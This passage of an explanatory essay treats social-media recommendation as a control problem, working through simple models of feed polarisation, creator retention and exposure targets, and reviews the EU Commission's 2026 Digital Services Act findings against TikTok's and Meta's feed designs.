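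Without a number, nobody, including TikTok, can tell whether the rule has worked, and the choice of number matters a lot. If the rule were that two dieting videos may never appear in a row, someone who watches 200 videos in an evening could still see 100 about dieting. The result also depends on how the software sorts videos into subjects. Martin mentions two trends that worried officials, "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". If the software counted these as different subjects, a feed that alternated between them would look varied.

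TikTok rates the risk to users that remains after its safeguards as medium. Isola points out that part of TikTok's evidence is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone several permitted videos on the same sad theme.

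Better evidence than removals may exist. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member, a 16-year-old boy who had watched one video after another about sadness and suicide, died by suicide in February 2022. In August, American senators demanded answers from the company. The case can't show whether the changes would have saved him, but with a control group that large, TikTok should have been able to measure how much they reduced long runs of such videos. If the results were good, it's hard to see why a risk report would rely on removals, although TikTok may have had legal reasons not to publish the comparison.

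Using a control group of this kind also means leaving some people without a safeguard to learn whether it works, a drawback most A/B tests don't have. The operator could keep the group small, exclude children and end the test as soon as the answer was clear. Detecting a large effect would take far fewer than 10% of TikTok's users.

### Recommendation as a control problem

A limit on repetition changes one feed at one time, but users and creators keep responding to it. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore use linked equations for the states of users, creators and the recommender. A creator's state might be what she makes and whether she stays on the platform, and the recommender's might be what it has learned. The operator sets the rules only for the recommender.

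Their simplest model is about a single subject. A user's interest *x* lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation pulls it towards *r*, the stance of the item she sees:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

The number α measures how strongly items influence a user. To maximise engagement, the system shows items with r = 1 to anyone whose interest is above 0.5, and items with r = 0 to everyone else. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.6 and 0.4 are at 0.86 and 0.14 after ten recommendations.

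Suppose the operator notices this and shows the keener user five balanced items, with r = 0.5. Her interest falls to 0.71. The operator then returns to the normal feed, and after seven more recommendations her interest is back above 0.86. A longer correction would only delay this, because balanced items move her interest toward 0.5 but never below it. When the correction ends, the system still treats her as keen and raises her interest again.

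De Pasquale and colleagues doubt rules that apply at a single moment, because such a rule can change where people are but does not stop the feedback loop that moved them there.

A permanent rule does better. For example, the system could show a randomly chosen item with probability ε and otherwise behave as before. If no user crosses the midpoint, keen users end up at 1 − ε/2 on average and the others at ε/2, so the gap between them is 1 − ε. With a fifth of the feed random, the gap settles at 0.8 instead of 1, which is a modest gain for so large a change.

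De Pasquale and colleagues assume engagement is proportional to x × r. On this measure, long-run average engagement falls from 0.50 to 0.41 when a fifth of the items are random. Their own simulations, with 100 users and 30 steps, repeated 200 times, show the same trade-off: more variety reduces both polarisation and engagement. They call random variety crude and suggest choosing items that differ from a user's views in one respect but match her tastes in others. For example, the system might show someone who loves baking a baker whose politics differ from hers.

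The trade-off assumes that people engage only with what they agree with, which the paper acknowledges is too simple. As Facebook found with comments, people also engage with things that enrage them. The model also leaves out friends. If someone mostly talks to people who think as she does, a more varied feed may not change much.

### Keeping a specialist creator

A feed that gives each user the best video today can leave her with a worse choice next month. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with three creators and three groups of users, where each user sees one creator's work. Groups 1 and 2 have 100 people each, and both value Creator 1's work at 0.9. Group 2 also values Creator 2's work at 0.4. Group 3 has ten people, who value Creator 2's work at 0.9 and Creator 1's at 0.2. No group values Creator 3's work much. A creator who gets less than about 10% of all showings will probably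 leave.

If everyone gets their favourite, Creator 2 gets only 10 of the 210 showings, or 4.8%, and leaves. Group 3 then has to make do with Creator 1. An operator could prevent this by guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of showings, or by making the minimum proportional to how much users value the creator's work. The table applies both rules to the example, each set so that Creator 2 gets 15% of showings. The fractions are averages.

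| Rule | Showings for Creators 1, 2 and 3 | Total value to users now | Creators likely to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 10, 0 | 189.0 | Creator 1 |
| At least 15% for every creator | 147, 31.5, 31.5 | 149.9 | All three |
| Minimum in proportion to value | 178, 31.5, 0.5 | 177.8 | Creators 1 and 2 |

The equal minimum makes 31 or 32 people watch somebody they don't like. The proportional minimum keeps Creator 2 while doing this to less than a third as many people. An equal minimum could still be the better rule in some cases, for instance if Creator 3 were the only person to express some political view.

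But neither rule increases the total. If the operator does nothing and Creator 2 leaves, the value to each user in group 3 falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the total becomes 182, which is still more than 177.8. In this example, the proportional rule takes a little from a large group to give a lot to ten people, and it has to do so for as long as Creator 2 needs the exposure. Many people would think that fair, but it doesn't support the paper's larger claim that fairness over time can improve a platform's overall performance. For that, the model would need some further benefit from fairness, such as helping creators improve through practice or keeping users who would leave the app if nobody served them. De Pasquale and colleagues discuss both possibilities but leave them out of this example.

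Researchers warn that no rule is good everywhere. In studies of lending, hiring and education, constraints meant to help a group have sometimes helped it, sometimes harmed it and sometimes had no effect, depending on how people respond.

### Meeting a target over time

An operator with a target for exposure doesn't have to meet it on every screen. Sports fans may use a news app more at weekends, so the app can show most of its sport then, when it costs the least in relevance. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller for this:

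Adjusted score = predicted value + gain × shortfall

The shortfall is how far a group of items is behind schedule, or zero if the group is ahead. Suppose an app's operator plans to give new creators 100 showings over ten hours. After four hours they should have had 40 but have had only 25, so the shortfall is 15. A gain of 0.01 then adds 0.15 to the score of each of their videos. A video with a predicted value of 0.50 now scores 0.65 and ranks above one that scores 0.60. The bonus disappears once the new creators catch up.

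This calculation is fast enough for a live feed. It began as a rule of thumb, but it also follows from a standard method for maximising relevance while meeting a target. In that method, the bonus rises while new creators are behind the target, until the ranking changes. If the gain were too small, the bonus would not change the order of any videos. If it were too large, new creators would fill the feed whenever they fell slightly behind.

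The same controller could enforce a limit if the operator reversed the sign and subtracted points from a subject that was ahead of schedule. But limiting the total over a period doesn't prevent long runs of videos on the same subject. Suppose an operator allows someone 70 dieting videos a week, an average of ten a day. If she doesn't open the app for six days, she is 60 behind schedule and could see 70 in one evening. To prevent such runs, the operator would need a much shorter period, which would remove some of the flexibility that kept the method's drawbacks small.

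The controller doesn't set its own targets either. De Pasquale and colleagues propose a slower planner that would set them to get the best expected total over the coming months. It might give more exposure to a group of users who have become less active to keep them from leaving, even if that lowers engagement now. The fast controller would then carry out the plan.

### What the operator would have to measure

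These methods need information that a platform may not have. The opinion model uses a person's true interest and how strongly each item changes it, but an operator sees only what that person clicks and watches. The creator example uses the value of each creator's work to each group, including groups that have hardly seen it. The controller can count only videos that somebody has labelled correctly. The planner needs predictions of how users and creators will respond to a feed that doesn't exist yet.

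Errors in these quantities can make a sensible rule fail. Suppose the app has seldom shown Creator 2's work, so the logs understate by half how much users value that creator. The proportional minimum would then provide about 16 showings instead of 31.5, or 7.5% of the total. In the model, this reduces the chance that Creator 2 stays from 99% to 8%. Showing the work to some randomly chosen users first would improve the estimate.

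De Pasquale and colleagues say that there are few validated models of how users change, and that long-term data, and data on what would have happened under a different feed, are hard to get. Their own simulations are deliberately simple and involve no real users. Recommender designers have nothing as reliable as what an autopilot engineer has, who can measure a plane's altitude and test many times how it responds to the controls.

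Control theory is therefore most useful at present for showing which rules can't work, even under favourable assumptions. The correction that lasted for five items failed in a model where the operator knew the user's interest exactly, and we wouldn't expect it to do better when the operator has to guess. Control theory is a weaker guide to how much variety or exposure a real platform should require. Its main advantage over an ordinary rule is that the operator has to write down the desired result and keep checking it, which meets the first two conditions of control. Whether it meets the third depends on the quality of the model.

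### The Digital Services Act

An operator may also be unwilling to change a profitable feed. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, is meant to put some pressure on operators to do so. Isola describes the Act's two central duties for very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, meaning risks to the public such as harm to mental health or elections, and to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

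The duties require the operator to examine its own system first. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video is allowed. Isola objects that TikTok then grouped repeated exposure with several other risks, such as social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gave the whole category a single severity rating of medium-high and a single probability rating of "likely". Readers cannot tell from these ratings how TikTok rated long runs of similar videos, or whether it examined what users were shown after a first video on a sensitive subject.

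If the Commission suspects that a platform has broken the law, it can investigate and issue preliminary findings, which set out its accusations and the reasons for them. The platform can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission also consults a board of national regulators. The Commission must complete these steps before it can rule that the platform has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform may also avoid a fine by offering changes. TikTok did this in a separate case about advertising, which ended in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

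Three sets of preliminary findings from 2026 concern the design of feeds.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to | Changes it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same four features | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less focused on engagement |
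| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos in For You | Rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find and use, test the algorithm regularly |

None of these is a decision. According to Világgazdaság, by November the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but had not fined it.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

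The February findings were mostly about features that keep people scrolling. The European Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring, in its risk assessment, signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also considers the safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up parental controls. TikTok strongly rejected the accusations (Tamsut, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*, 2026).

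A tool that is easy to dismiss may still work. Someone who dismisses a reminder to stop may have sensibly decided to watch one more video. The Commission would reply that constant new content puts people into "autopilot mode", where dismissing a reminder is hardly a decision. Researchers could settle this better by experiment than by argument. They could give some users a reminder that is harder to dismiss, then ask them a month later whether they were glad of it.

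The November findings address the recommender itself more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can do harm when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action before.

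Martin reports that the investigators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One official described chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. The investigators used internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm.

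This is encouraging for the second condition of control, because it suggests that a regulator can find out what a feed does to people without understanding every model inside it. But the officials kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't check the result. Researchers also have trouble collecting their own data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access to data, as EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports.

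TikTok disputes the November findings. Its spokesperson told POLITICO that several of the Commission's statements were fundamentally inaccurate and misrepresented how the platform works and its commitment to safety, according to Világgazdaság. The company has the right to see the evidence, so it can answer in detail. Until it does, the claim that viewing time outweighs "not interested" remains the Commission's reading of documents the public hasn't seen. The reading is plausible because a feed trained on engagement has far more data on viewing than on button presses.

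The findings against Meta resemble TikTok's February case more than its November one. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission faults Meta for disregarding information about minors' use at night and about how optimising Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use. Time-management tools are on by default for teenagers, who can easily dismiss them. Meta, like TikTok, can examine the files and reply in writing.

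Some lawyers doubt the case is sound. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable and suggests that it makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The law requires effective measures but leaves much room for argument about which ones. A court could agree that Meta assessed its risks badly without requiring it to switch off autoplay.

The procedure is also slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta on 16 May 2024 and published these findings almost 26 months later. At ten model launches a week, the rate Meta gave for Instagram in 2025, the platform would have launched more than 1,000 models in that time. A regulator this slow can't approve individual models, but it can set a result that the platform has to achieve with whatever models it uses, and check that result repeatedly.

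The Commission hasn't publicly said what result would count as "effective", and neither its tests nor TikTok's tolerance for repetition has been disclosed. The Commission could give the word a clear meaning by requiring, for example, that no more than 5% of users get over 20 videos on self-harm or extreme dieting in a day. The exact figures would be hard to justify, and platforms might aim just below the limit, but TikTok and the Commission could then argue about a measurement.

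### What removing watch time might cause

Of the changes the Commission suggests, disabling viewing time as a signal would alter the recommender most. It should help a user who lingers on dieting videos without liking any, because her viewing time would no longer lead the recommender to show her more of them. It would do less for someone who also likes and shares such videos. Giving more weight to users' stated wishes could even increase exposure for someone with an eating disorder, who might ask for these videos explicitly.

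The operator would also lose its most plentiful data, which is watch times. Suppose 2% of viewers like a certain video. After 1,000 showings, the operator has 1,000 watch times but only about 20 likes. If watch times vary about as much as their average, the operator can estimate that average to within roughly 3%. Estimating the rate of likes as precisely would take about 49,000 showings. Popular creators would reach that number quickly, but new creators and those who work in less common languages might never reach it. The feed could therefore become worse at finding good videos by unknown people.

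If recommendations depended on likes and other button presses, the system would have little direct information about people who seldom press anything. Their feeds would have to be based on what is popular or on the likes of people who seem similar. People who press buttons often would have more influence over what everyone else sees, though they may not be typical users. Fraudsters could also concentrate on buying likes.

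The effect on creators depends on what replaces watch time. If comments get the most weight, some creators will post things that start arguments, as publishers and political parties did on Facebook after 2018. If surveys get the most weight, creators can't easily fake real viewers' answers, but the feed would rely mostly on predicted answers, which may be inaccurate.

An operator could also remove watch time from its ranking formula and still optimise for it. A feed can use watch time as part of a user's recorded history, as something the model predicts, and as the measure by which staff decide which version to release. If TikTok removed the first two uses but still released whichever version kept people watching longest, the feed would probably favour long viewing again after enough A/B tests. A regulator would therefore have to look at how the company chooses between versions as well as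 at the ranking formula.

The wording of a rule can leave a similar gap. Martin reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Read literally, the provision would allow a feed that gave 99% of the weight to engagement and 1% to a survey.

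A gradual release could test these predicted side effects. TikTok could stop using viewing time in a few countries, keep it in similar ones, and compare how many people get long runs of videos on the same sensitive subject, how often new creators find an audience and what users say about their feeds. Testing whole countries would work better than testing a random 5% of users, because local creators would have a reason to adapt. The test would need to run for months, and TikTok would have to train separate models for the two groups of countries to keep their data apart.
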